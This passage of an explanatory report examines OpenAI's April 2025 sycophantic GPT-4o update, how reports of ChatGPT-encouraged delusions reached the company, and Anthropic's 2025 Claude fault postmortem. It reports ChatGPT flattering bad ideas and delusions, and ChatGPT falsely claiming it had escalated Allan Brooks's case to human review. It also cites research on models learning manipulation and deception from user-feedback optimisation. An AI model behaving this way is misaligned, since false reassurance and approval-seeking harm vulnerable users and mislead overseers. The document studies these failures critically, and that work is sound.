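- **Hands-on testing** consists of conversations between the model and experienced model designers, who judge whether its answers feel helpful and respectful. OpenAI informally calls these sessions "vibe checks".
- **Safety evaluations** mostly test for direct harm by a malicious user, and also cover the model's answers on subjects such as suicide and health. A bad result can block a launch. For its most advanced models and for risky new products, OpenAI adds tests for severe dangers such as bioweapons, and asks people inside and outside the company to attack the model.
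- **A/B tests** give the new version to a small number of users. OpenAI then compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their choices between paired answers and their patterns of use with those of other users.

The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the A/B tests suggested that people liked the model. In hands-on testing, however, some expert testers indicated that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had no evaluation for flattery in its launch process, although its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. OpenAI had therefore written down the right behaviour, at least roughly, in the sense used earlier for bug reports.

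OpenAI maintains that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times report based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes a more specific warning. OpenAI had A/B tested a handful of its many candidate versions. Users preferred the answers of one, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. But Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees told the journalists that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

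Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed flattery on Slack but never entered it as a finding in the formal review. In that case, OpenAI had a problem with its internal channel as well as with its metrics. The people best placed to identify the flattery had done so, but the decision-makers heard only that the model was "slightly off", which is much easier to overrule than "this model tells people that bad ideas are brilliant".

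OpenAI considered withholding an update with good test results because of "the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

### Five days in April

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained almost at once. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Another posted a screenshot of the chatbot encouraging someone who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, Fortune reported.

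OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. According to a user known as Pliny, quoted in Goldman (2025), the old prompt instructed ChatGPT to match the user's "vibe" and tone, while the new one instructed it to be direct and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". On Monday OpenAI started restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

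The change of prompt was quick, but Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, doubts that such instructions can solve the problem. He told Goldman that a developer who tries to train flattery out of a model might only teach it not to flatter "when it'll be obvious". Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that the rollback restored a version from late March, called GG, that was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. An A/B test that compared a new version only with GG would have used a baseline that was already too flattering.

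### How ratings became part of the fault

When OpenAI trains a model such as GPT-4o, it starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it further on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and the training system scores them and adjusts the model to make higher-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, weighted by OpenAI, for qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users.

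The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users. Users can't click on every answer a model writes in training, so developers normally use past clicks to train a second model, which predicts how users would rate a new answer. OpenAI's report does not give the exact method or the weights.

In a hypothetical example, a model in training writes two replies to the plan of Daniel, the café saver from earlier sections. One is candid about the risk to his savings, and the other calls the plan brave. The scores below are invented, and higher is better. The candid reply scores slightly higher on the main signal, but the flattering one scores much higher on the rating signal.

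| | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---:|---:|
| Main signal | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Rating signal | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Combined score if ratings have 10% of the weight | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Combined score if ratings have 40% of the weight | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Training still favours candour when ratings make up 10 per cent of the score, but it favours flattery once they make up more than a quarter, even though nobody has changed the main signal or decided that the model should flatter. OpenAI similarly believes that the combined changes weakened the primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so OpenAI does not blame ratings alone. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler diagnosis from inside the company, that it had given too much weight to exchanges users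 liked.

OpenAI then A/B tested the model, partly by counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained to earn approval will tend to do well on such a test, whether it has become more helpful or merely more pleasing. The ratings could have exposed flattery if people had disliked it, but training had already pushed the model towards whatever people rated highly. The test therefore gave OpenAI much less independent confirmation than it seemed to.

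OpenAI already relied on user approval before the April update. The Wall Street Journal reported that it had trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". According to the passages quoted by ziyunli, in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, early versions trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning. But users liked them, so engineers kept using these preference signals, although some staff warned that overuse could make the model unsafe.

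Researchers had published a similar warning. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), some systems trained on feedback from simulated users developed harmful behaviour aimed at particular users. The paper advises against optimising for user feedback at all. Because the users were simulated, it shows that this can happen, but not how often it happens in a commercial product.

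However, learning from preferences does not always make flattery worse. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) examined Starling, a language model trained with a reward model that had learned from preferences. Starling was sycophantic. It was more positive about a poem 70 per cent of the time when the user liked the poem, and more negative 93 per cent of the time when the user disliked it. Yet the reward model did not seem to have caused this. The paper suggests that the reward model may have been too small to learn to favour flattery, and notes that a language model had generated the preference data. Its results are therefore a poor guide to what happens when a company trains on clicks from people who enjoy praise.

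### What an average leaves out

Suppose an update raises approval of ordinary answers from 70 to 72 per cent but encourages a delusion in one conversation in a thousand. Even if every deluded user clicked thumbs-down, overall approval would still be about 71.9 per cent, and the update would look like an improvement. The average counts every thumbs-down equally, whether the user disliked a recipe or suffered serious harm.

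A small trial may also contain no severe cases. If a fault seriously harms one user in 10,000, there is about a 61 per cent chance that it will seriously harm nobody in a trial of 5,000 users. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the same rate would mean 50,000 people seriously harmed after launch.

A rating also covers only one answer, while Daniel's difficulty built up over a month of evenings. OpenAI conceded in its first statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for models that serve users' long-term well-being, says more generally that validating questionable ideas tends to score well in short-term evaluations.

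More data would not solve all of this, because people harmed by flattery often click thumbs-up. Someone who is told his plan is brave usually believes it and has no reason to suspect a malfunction. Maria's brother, who believed ChatGPT had helped him discover a suppressed law of physics, would probably have rated those conversations highly, and his ratings would have counted in favour of the version that was hurting him. Maria could see the harm, but she had no answer of her own to rate.

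Users who notice flattery may not report it either. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that some stopped talking to the chatbot and used it only for practical tasks. In usage figures, they might look like customers who found the tool convenient. One user in the study described the opposite response: "Out of loneliness, you begin accepting it."

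Users complained quickly in April, although the A/B test had shown nothing wrong. The number of users must have mattered, because even a tiny share of hundreds of millions is enough people to be heard. People could also compare their conversations in public. A test user who is told that she is a genius sees only her own conversation, whereas someone reading X can see that other users are told the same thing. And the person who proposed the soggy cereal café already knew that it was a bad idea, which made the reply useful as evidence in a way that Daniel's was not, since Daniel had hoped that his café was a good one.

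### When staff impressions should count

There is a reasonable case for favouring metrics over testers' impressions most of the time, because testers have their own tastes and any change of style will bother somebody. People also remember the April 2025 update because the testers were right about it. OpenAI's report does not include the number of earlier updates that drew similar remarks and turned out fine.

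This objection could be serious. Suppose that five of every 100 updates have a serious fault that the metrics miss. Testers sense something wrong in four of those five, but they also have doubts about 29 of the 95 sound updates. Only four of their 33 warnings, about 12 per cent, would be correct. A company that cancelled every update that drew a warning would lose about seven sound updates for each faulty one it stopped.

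Users' impressions can also favour the more harmful model. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was less validating than GPT-4o, and experts whom Hill and Valentino-DeVries consulted agreed that it was safer. But some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. A company that acted on such complaints alone might have withdrawn the safer model.

But a company can also respond to a warning by delaying an update to test it further. A 12 per cent chance of a grave fault is more than double the starting rate of 5 per cent, and for a product with 500 million users it easily justifies another week of testing. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, so testing each one for an extra week would have added only five weeks in total.

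The extra week would also give staff time to test the testers' impressions. If testers think a model validates too much, engineers can write several hundred bad business plans, show them to the old and new versions and count how often each version approves. They can learn whether the new version praises bad plans more often without agreeing on exactly how much encouragement is right. Anthropic had already developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. This kind of test would not catch every subtle form of flattery, but it would probably have caught the model's praise for the soggy cereal café.

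Metrics should outrank impressions when they measure the thing in dispute. If a tester feels that a model has become worse at algebra but a good algebra test shows improvement, the company should trust the test. In April 2025 the testers were worried about GPT-4o's manner, and no launch test measured flattery. The nearest figures measured how much people enjoyed the model. A flattering model could score well on those, so they were a poor reason to dismiss the testers' concern.

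### What OpenAI promised and what followed

In its May report, OpenAI promised to consider blocking launches over behavioural issues such as deception, unreliability and personality, based on qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It said it would give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision, add evaluations for sycophancy and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase and give direct feedback before launch. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations, because it had not proactively announced the April update and its release notes had contained too little detail.

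These commitments are sensible, and the alpha phase could collect the explanations that a thumbs-up doesn't give. The volunteers would need to include some people who test the model with bad ideas, because a group of enthusiasts who just enjoy using it would have the same weakness as the A/B test.

GPT-5's more restrained manner suggests that OpenAI took flattery seriously as a problem, though it doesn't show whether testers now have more influence over a launch. But in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" because of competition and told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

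In a "code red" memo later that year, Altman called for more training on users' one-click feedback, as opposed to professional evaluations, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Low (2025) reposted. He reportedly believed that OpenAI had mitigated the worst effects of such training and could now benefit from the engagement it produced. More training on ratings makes good ratings in an A/B test weaker evidence that a model is sound, and leaves OpenAI more dependent on testers who can tell when a model is trying too hard to please. It does not in itself break the promises OpenAI made in May, which mostly concerned how the company would decide whether to launch a model.

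## How reports of delusions among ChatGPT users reached OpenAI

In 2025, some people who talked to ChatGPT for hours a day came to hold false beliefs, which the chatbot's replies encouraged. OpenAI's leaders first noticed this through emails in March, when the company had no category for the harm and no team searching for it. In October, OpenAI published a definition of the harm and an estimate of its scale. By then, users, relatives and doctors had also noticed the harm, but most had no good way to tell the people who train the model.

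### The emails of March 2025

In March 2025 Sam Altman and other leaders at OpenAI received a wave of strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them better than any human could and was revealing deep truths about the universe. Altman passed the emails to some of his lieutenants to investigate. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the emails "got it on our radar" as a behaviour the company hadn't seen before.

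The people who sent these emails thought something wonderful had happened to them, so they would have had no reason to fill in a form for reporting problems. But a person who thinks he has learned a cosmic secret may well want to tell somebody important. The warning got through because Altman found the messages odd enough to forward, which is an unreliable way to learn about a harm.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't describe what the lieutenants found. They report that OpenAI's investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material at the time, and that the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. OpenAI came to understand the problem through the emails, users' posts online, the flattering GPT-4o update in April, and a study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The study included 981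 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though people who were already lonely or unwell may have used it more.

In June, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told colleagues what his team was doing to protect vulnerable users. Afterwards, some colleagues approached him at lunch or on Slack and described the difficult experiences of their own relatives and friends. In August, five months after the emails, OpenAI released GPT-5, which pushed back more against delusional thinking.

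Kwon's remark that the behaviour was new is only partly convincing, because OpenAI already had good reason to look for users in distress. In 2020, some OpenAI employees worried about Replika, an app that used the company's technology to provide artificial friends, because users said they relied on it to manage depression and suicidal feelings. Other employees argued that adults should be free to use such an app. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, found that OpenAI's model sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance on eating disorders and suicide. She told the journalists that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". The Replika dispute concerned dependence and dangerous advice, so Kwon may be right that shared delusions were new.

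### Allan Brooks's support tickets

Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Ontario, told NPR (2026) that he had used ChatGPT for a couple of years for questions such as whether his dog would die after eating shepherd's pie. In May 2025 he asked it to explain pi, and over the next three weeks he came to believe he had invented a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting global payments. His lawyers set out his account in the Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025). Its claims remain allegations, but Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, obtained the full transcript from Brooks, and Adler's analysis supports the main outline.

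According to the Tech Justice Law Project, Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time it reassured him. He had noticed that something might be wrong, but he kept asking the chatbot about it. At ChatGPT's urging, he also emailed the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and other bodies to warn them about his discovery. They could not have learned of a fault in ChatGPT from his emails, because he didn't yet know of one himself. He began to break free of the delusion when he described the discovery to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)".

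Brooks then asked ChatGPT to alert OpenAI. It replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI", and later that the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident". Neither statement was true. Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* that Adler, despite his four years at OpenAI, found the replies so convincing that he asked the company whether ChatGPT could now escalate conversations, and OpenAI confirmed that it could not.

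A false acknowledgement of this kind is worse than silence because it gives people who might have tried again a reason to stop. They read that a safety team is reviewing the case when OpenAI has no report of it.

Brooks emailed OpenAI's support address to "formally report a deeply troubling experience", warned that others might be less lucky, and offered full transcripts. Zeff (2025) reports in *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* that Brooks received several automated messages before he reached a person. According to the Tech Justice Law Project, the support agent wrote that his experience "goes beyond typical hallucinations or errors" and revealed a critical failure in OpenAI's safeguards. But Adler found that support's replies were largely generic or misdirected. Nolan reports that they included advice on personalisation settings and that nobody escalated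 the case to the Trust & Safety team.

Brooks's report was about as good as OpenAI could hope to get, because he had recovered, could describe what had happened, and had the whole conversation. If his ticket didn't reach the right team, a vaguer one from a frightened relative would have had little chance of reaching it.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company, with guidance from mental health experts, had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. That may well be true, but this is about the model and doesn't explain how OpenAI handled his emails. Adler recommends staffing support teams appropriately. According to Zeff, OpenAI has described its plan as an effort to "reimagine support as an AI operating model". An AI system might sort tickets faster than people do, but someone like Brooks would then have to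 report harm from one AI system to another.

OpenAI might also have found the case without a ticket. In March 2025 it and the MIT Media Lab had released classifiers, programs that label messages for traits such as excessive validation. Adler later ran them on one of Brooks's conversations, which contained more than 200 replies from ChatGPT. They flagged 83 per cent of the replies for over-validation, 86 per cent for unwavering agreement and 91 per cent for affirming that the user was unique. The rates varied between Brooks's conversations, and it's hard to know how unusual they were without figures for ordinary chats. Still, rates this high across more than 200 replies seem a good reason for a person to review the conversation. Adler told Nolan that the signal "was disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

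Brooks's lawyers allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to keep people engaged at the expense of their safety. His suit is now part of a coordinated proceeding in California, according to the Tech Justice Law Project's *Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*. The lawyers also argue that OpenAI was aware of his condition, citing a message in which ChatGPT listed his missed meals and lost sleep. This argument looks weak because text in a chat is no evidence that an employee has read it, as the false escalations show. His emails to support are much better evidence of what the company knew, although he sent them after most of the damage had happened.

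### Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission

In March 2025, OpenAI's leaders were reading emails to Altman from people delighted with their ChatGPT conversations. That same month, a woman in Utah complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. She reported that her son was having a delusional breakdown and that ChatGPT was advising him not to take his medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous. She had not raised it with OpenAI because she couldn't find a phone number.

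Her complaint appears in Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’*, which draws on a public records request. The FTC had received 93 complaints about ChatGPT in about a year. They included subscriptions that were hard to cancel, fake ChatGPT sites and bad advice on feeding a puppy, so not all of them were about delusions. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* describes a later request that produced about 200 complaints about several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The two sets may overlap. The agency had removed the names, and neither outlet could verify the claims.

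The contents of the complaints are more useful than the totals. In April 2025 a user in Pennsylvania complained that ChatGPT claimed it had escalated a problem to human support and was contacting staff every hour. ChatGPT gave Brooks similar assurances about seven weeks later. Anyone who had seen both reports could have tested for the fault by asking ChatGPT to contact OpenAI and recording what it claimed to have done. This fault is closer to an ordinary bug than most of the harms in these complaints, because the correct answer is clear and an engineer can try the request repeatedly.

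The FTC's database, Consumer Sentinel, exists to share information among law enforcement agencies. The FTC uses complaints to direct its investigations and warn the public about fraud, but it doesn't respond to each one. Its spokesperson did not tell FedScoop whether it was using the ChatGPT complaints to investigate any AI company. A complaint might eventually contribute to a legal case, but it's a slow and uncertain way to tell an engineer about a fault.

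These complaints are also difficult to assess. One person cited as evidence that ChatGPT had "admitted" it was programmed to deceive users, but a chatbot that agrees too readily will also agree with accusations against it, so the admission proves very little. Another complainant accused OpenAI of stealing a "soulprint", then ended by asking for help and describing feeling very alone. An analyst who checked only whether the accusation was true would dismiss the complaint and miss a person in distress. Whoever triages such reports has to separate what happened to the writer from the writer's explanation of it.

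Two credible reports of psychological harm may call for opposite remedies. One person in FedScoop's set of complaints described shaking uncontrollably and being unable to eat after OpenAI abruptly removed GPT-4o. A simple count of mental health complaints would group this one with the Utah mother's.

### Reports from people who are not the user

On 19 May, Brooks told ChatGPT that his brother thought Brooks was suffering from some kind of mania. ChatGPT replied that this was discovery, not delusion, and that his brother had not been there for the whole process. By 24 May, Brooks knew the discovery was false. His brother had noticed the problem before he did, but had no conversation of his own to report. Neither did Maria, whose brother believed he had found a suppressed law of physics.

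Friends and relatives may also not know what to call the problem. A man named David told 404 Media that talking to a friend who had been using ChatGPT felt like talking to a cult member, but he had no way to describe what was happening until he heard the phrase "AI psychosis". The phrase, which isn't a medical diagnosis, gave people something to search for. That matters when the alternative is to choose between the categories "billing" and "technical issue".

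Doctors are sometimes better placed than a single family to report these cases, because a psychiatrist may have the transcript, a clinical judgement and several patients to compare. A psychiatrist named Sakata told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that most of his patients in such cases had shown him their chats on a phone, and one had brought a printout. In the remaining cases, relatives mentioned the chatbot. However, patient confidentiality limits what a psychiatrist can send to a company.

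Affected users may report the harm themselves, but often late. Michael Lines sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that ChatGPT drove him into a religious mania in which he attempted suicide. His claims are untested. It took him six months to feel ready to review his logs, according to Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026). Such a delay is understandable, but it is a problem for any reporting channel because the company may have replaced the model by then and can answer, as OpenAI did about Brooks, that the conversations took place with an earlier version.

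When a user does go back through the logs, there may be no obvious message to report. The first answer Brooks received about pi was a correct definition. A later one was hedged, beginning "If we're right in even a partial sense". By 13 May ChatGPT was telling him he had cracked 1024-bit encryption keys. This was clearly false, but he believed it, and no one else was reading the conversation yet.

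The Human Line Project accepts the kinds of accounts that these channels miss. Etienne Brisson, a Canadian then aged 25, founded it as a support group for people who had experienced delusional spirals with chatbots, and it collects accounts from users and their families. The Pulitzer Center describes how Jim, who became unwell while talking to xAI's chatbot Grok, found the group months later when an article about Brisson appeared by chance on his new phone. The group can listen to a mother who has no transcript, and it can compare cases across companies, which a single company's support desk cannot do.

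But its collection can't show how common the problem is, because it will contain few people who are still deluded or who never connected their illness with a chatbot. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a New York Times investigation found nearly 50 mental health crises during ChatGPT conversations. Nine of those people were hospitalised and three died. Both sets of cases show that the problem deserves attention, but nobody can calculate a rate from either without knowing how many users had similar conversations and stayed well.

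### OpenAI's estimates of October 2025

Only OpenAI could search the conversations themselves. It published its first estimates on 27 October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*. The figures in the middle column are its percentages applied to the 800 million weekly users it had at the time.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people | Share of messages |
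|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people appear in more than one row. For messages, the suicide row also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

To produce these figures, OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to the signs of distress and to good and bad replies. Outside clinicians reviewed its definitions. Heidecke's team then analysed a statistical sample of conversations, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Casual inspection would probably have missed the problem, because at a rate of one message in 10,000, an employee who read a thousand messages at random would have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no sign of psychosis or mania.

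Because such signs are rare, small detection errors can also change the estimate a lot. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 300 in every million users show them and a detection system catches 270 of those users. If the system also wrongly flags four in every 10,000 of the other users, that adds about 400 people. The total is then 670 per million, or about 0.07 per cent, and roughly 60 per cent of those flagged are false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and accepts some false positives to find more of the real cases, but it did not publish its error rates. The true figure could be well below 560,000, or above it if the system misses many people.

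The 560,000 figure also doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT made ill, because some users would have had psychosis or mania without it. To estimate how much ChatGPT contributes, researchers would need to follow similar people who used different models, or none, and compare how many became unwell.

The estimates add scale to the anecdotes. If even 1% of the 560,000 were receiving replies that made them worse, that would be 5,600 people in a single week, whereas a company that knows of only 50 cases can plausibly treat them as freak events.

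OpenAI also measured the model's responses, and estimated that its latest update to GPT-5 had cut undesirable ones in difficult mental health conversations by 65 per cent compared with the August version. On a deliberately hard test of more than 1,000 such conversations, the share of acceptable responses rose from 27 to 92 per cent. OpenAI's own automated graders produced those scores, but clinicians who compared 677 responses also found 39 per cent fewer undesirable ones from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another about what counted as a good response only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, depending on the topic.

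OpenAI revised its Model Spec to state more explicitly that its models should avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may relate to mental distress. It also added psychosis, mania and emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. An employee who received Brooks's email after these changes could at least have compared it with a written standard.

### Later safeguards and the routes open to relatives

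In September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it planned to route sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and to introduce parental controls. It also added reminders to take breaks during long sessions.

In December 2025 a coalition of 42 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies to demand better safeguards, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). Storyboard18 reports that the coalition asked the companies to publish "detection and response timelines for sycophantic and delusional outputs". Companies already give people who report security vulnerabilities a target time for a first reply, and the attorneys general wanted something similar for a harm that most companies had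 been handling through customer support.

The newest safeguards concentrate on suicide and violence. In May 2026 OpenAI began giving ChatGPT short notes on earlier safety concerns to help it recognise risks that build up over several conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) limits the notes to suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and names biology and cyber safety as areas where the company may try similar methods next. The notes would also suit delusions well, since these can build up in the same way, as Brooks's did over three weeks.

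The same month, OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, which involves relatives directly. According to its *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), an adult user can nominate one other adult, who must accept. If OpenAI's automated systems detect a serious risk of self-harm, trained staff review the situation, ideally within an hour. If they agree that the risk is serious, the contact receives a short message that advises checking in with the user and includes none of the conversation.

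This could save lives, but it sends information from OpenAI to the family, and Maria needs to send information to OpenAI. Her brother would also have had to nominate her beforehand. Even then, his belief in a suppressed law of physics would not trigger a message unless he also talked about harming himself.

In June 2026, OpenAI's help pages described two general ways to report a problem to the company. A user can click thumbs-down on a message and choose "Safety or Legal concern", which requires access to the chat. Anyone without that access can use a web form for conversations and other content that may break OpenAI's terms of use or the law. Maria could try the form, but she would have to present her worry about her brother as a complaint about content, and it isn't obvious which rule a flattering reply about physics would break.

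OpenAI has reasons to be careful with reports from relatives. An estranged husband could file one to harass his wife, and staff who read her conversations because of it would invade her privacy even if they told him nothing. But OpenAI's staff already read some conversations without an outside report. OpenAI says that when its systems flag possible violence, reviewers examine the surrounding conversation and patterns of behaviour over time. A relative's report could prompt a similar check, perhaps only when OpenAI's classifiers also found something worrying in the account. OpenAI would not have to tell the relative what it found, or even confirm that the account exists.

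## How user complaints exposed faults in Claude in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 and again in March 2026, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse, while the company's own evaluations showed nothing wrong. Both times Anthropic eventually found real causes and published a report on them. Of the six causes, four were ordinary programming or configuration errors and two were deliberate product changes. None came from what a model had learned in training. But most of the complaints looked nothing like bug reports. People felt that Claude had become less intelligent, and others using the same model in the same week replied that it was fine.

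### Three faults in August 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) dates the first fault to 5 August, when the company mistakenly began sending some ordinary Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers it was preparing for a version of the model that could take in a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once. Those servers gave worse answers to the ordinary requests. At first the fault affected 0.8 per cent of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased the number sent to the wrong ones, and the share reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August.

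On 25 August a misconfiguration made some servers choose tokens that should almost never appear. An answer to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and code might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 for about three days and Sonnet 4 for about eight.

The last fault was in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip. Anthropic's software used a fast, approximate method to find the most likely candidates for each token, but the compiler's version of that method sometimes returned completely wrong results that left out the most likely one. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the error until late August, when engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem.

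The compiler error appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed the error in Haiku 3.5, its small model, and later rolled back the change for Opus 3 because users' reports about that model were consistent with the same error. It could not reproduce the error in Sonnet 4, but rolled back the change there too as a precaution.

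Because three faults were running at once, users' reports contradicted one another. An Opus user might see stray Thai characters while a Sonnet user got a poor answer without them. Routing was also "sticky", which meant that a person whose request reached the wrong server would probably get the same server for the next one. One person could therefore get repeated poor answers while a colleague noticed nothing. Customers who used Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service were less affected, since misrouting there peaked at 0.18 per cent.

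About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. This is consistent with the 0.8 per cent figure because people send many messages. If someone sends 45 messages, each with an independent 0.8 per cent chance of being misrouted, there is about a 30 per cent chance of at least one being misrouted. Many of those users may therefore have seen one or two odd replies among dozens of good ones.

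Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A coding test that checks only the finished program would record a success even if Claude had made an error and corrected it.

It was also reasonable to doubt the complaints. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Willison observed on 30 August that complaints of a decline often turn out to be unfounded. He considered this case notable because Anthropic had just admitted that a faulty upgrade had degraded Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours.

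### Complaints against background noise

According to Anthropic, the early reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, which can let a real fault go unnoticed.

Suppose a chatbot has a million sessions a day, and 0.5 per cent of normal sessions lead to a complaint. On an ordinary day, that makes 5,000 complaints. The number varies by about 500 from day to day. Chance alone would make it vary by only about 70, but outages, new releases and popular posts also affect it. Now suppose a fault appears, and 5 per cent of faulty sessions lead to a complaint.

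| | Fault in 0.8% of sessions | Fault in 16% of sessions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Faulty sessions | 8,000 | 160,000 |
| Complaints from those sessions | 400 | 8,000 |
| Complaints they would have produced anyway | 40 | 800 |
| Extra complaints | 360 | 7,200 |
| Total for the day | 5,360 | 12,200 |

The smaller fault adds 360 complaints, which is less than the usual daily variation, so a manager who saw 5,360 would have no reason to investigate. The larger fault more than doubles the total. The real events were roughly similar, in that some users noticed a decline in early August, but Anthropic didn't start investigating until late in the month, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent.

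The smaller fault would be easy to see if staff knew which server had handled the session behind each complaint. The 8,000 sessions on the wrong servers would normally produce 40 complaints, but they produced 400. A tenfold rise in one group is noticeable even when the total hardly changes. Statistical tests can search pooled reports for such groups, but only if each report records its group.

Anthropic knew that online complaints were increasing but said it "lacked a clear way to connect these to each of our recent changes". Even when negative reports spiked on 29 August, staff did not immediately suspect the server change they had made that day, because it seemed routine.

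### Conversations that engineers could not read

Anthropic's privacy and security controls limit when engineers may read users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback. The company acknowledged that these controls protected users but also kept engineers from seeing the examples they needed to identify or reproduce the faults.

Weaker privacy rules would have made diagnosis faster, but users would have lost important protection. Programmers give Claude Code their employers' unpublished code, and other people tell Claude about their health. Some faults can be detected without anyone reading conversations. Software can count Thai characters in replies to English questions, and Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. Answers from the wrong server were harder to detect because they were only somewhat worse and contained nothing so simple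 to count.

Anthropic's main solution is to ask for consent one conversation at a time. A Claude Code user who types /feedback sends the company the full conversation, including any code in it. Under the August 2025 version of its *Data usage* policy, Anthropic kept these transcripts for only 30 days and promised not to train generative models on them. This protected users' privacy, but Anthropic would have deleted a transcript sent on 5 August, when the misrouting began, by 4 September, when it deployed the fix. Engineers would have had little time to compare the start of the episode with the end.

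By May 2026, *Data usage* gave the retention period as five years. The policy also described a satisfaction survey inside Claude Code that records only the user's rating. Claude Code may then ask separately whether Anthropic can look at the transcript, and it uploads nothing unless the user agrees. Anthropic keeps transcripts shared this way for up to six months and says it cannot use them for training. This arrangement seems better than a rating alone, which gives no explanation, or a command that many users will never discover.

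The /feedback command is off by default for customers who use Claude Code through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and organisations that have arranged for Anthropic to keep none of their data are never asked for a transcript. A lack of complaints from these customers is therefore weak evidence that their service is working well.

### Three product changes in spring 2026

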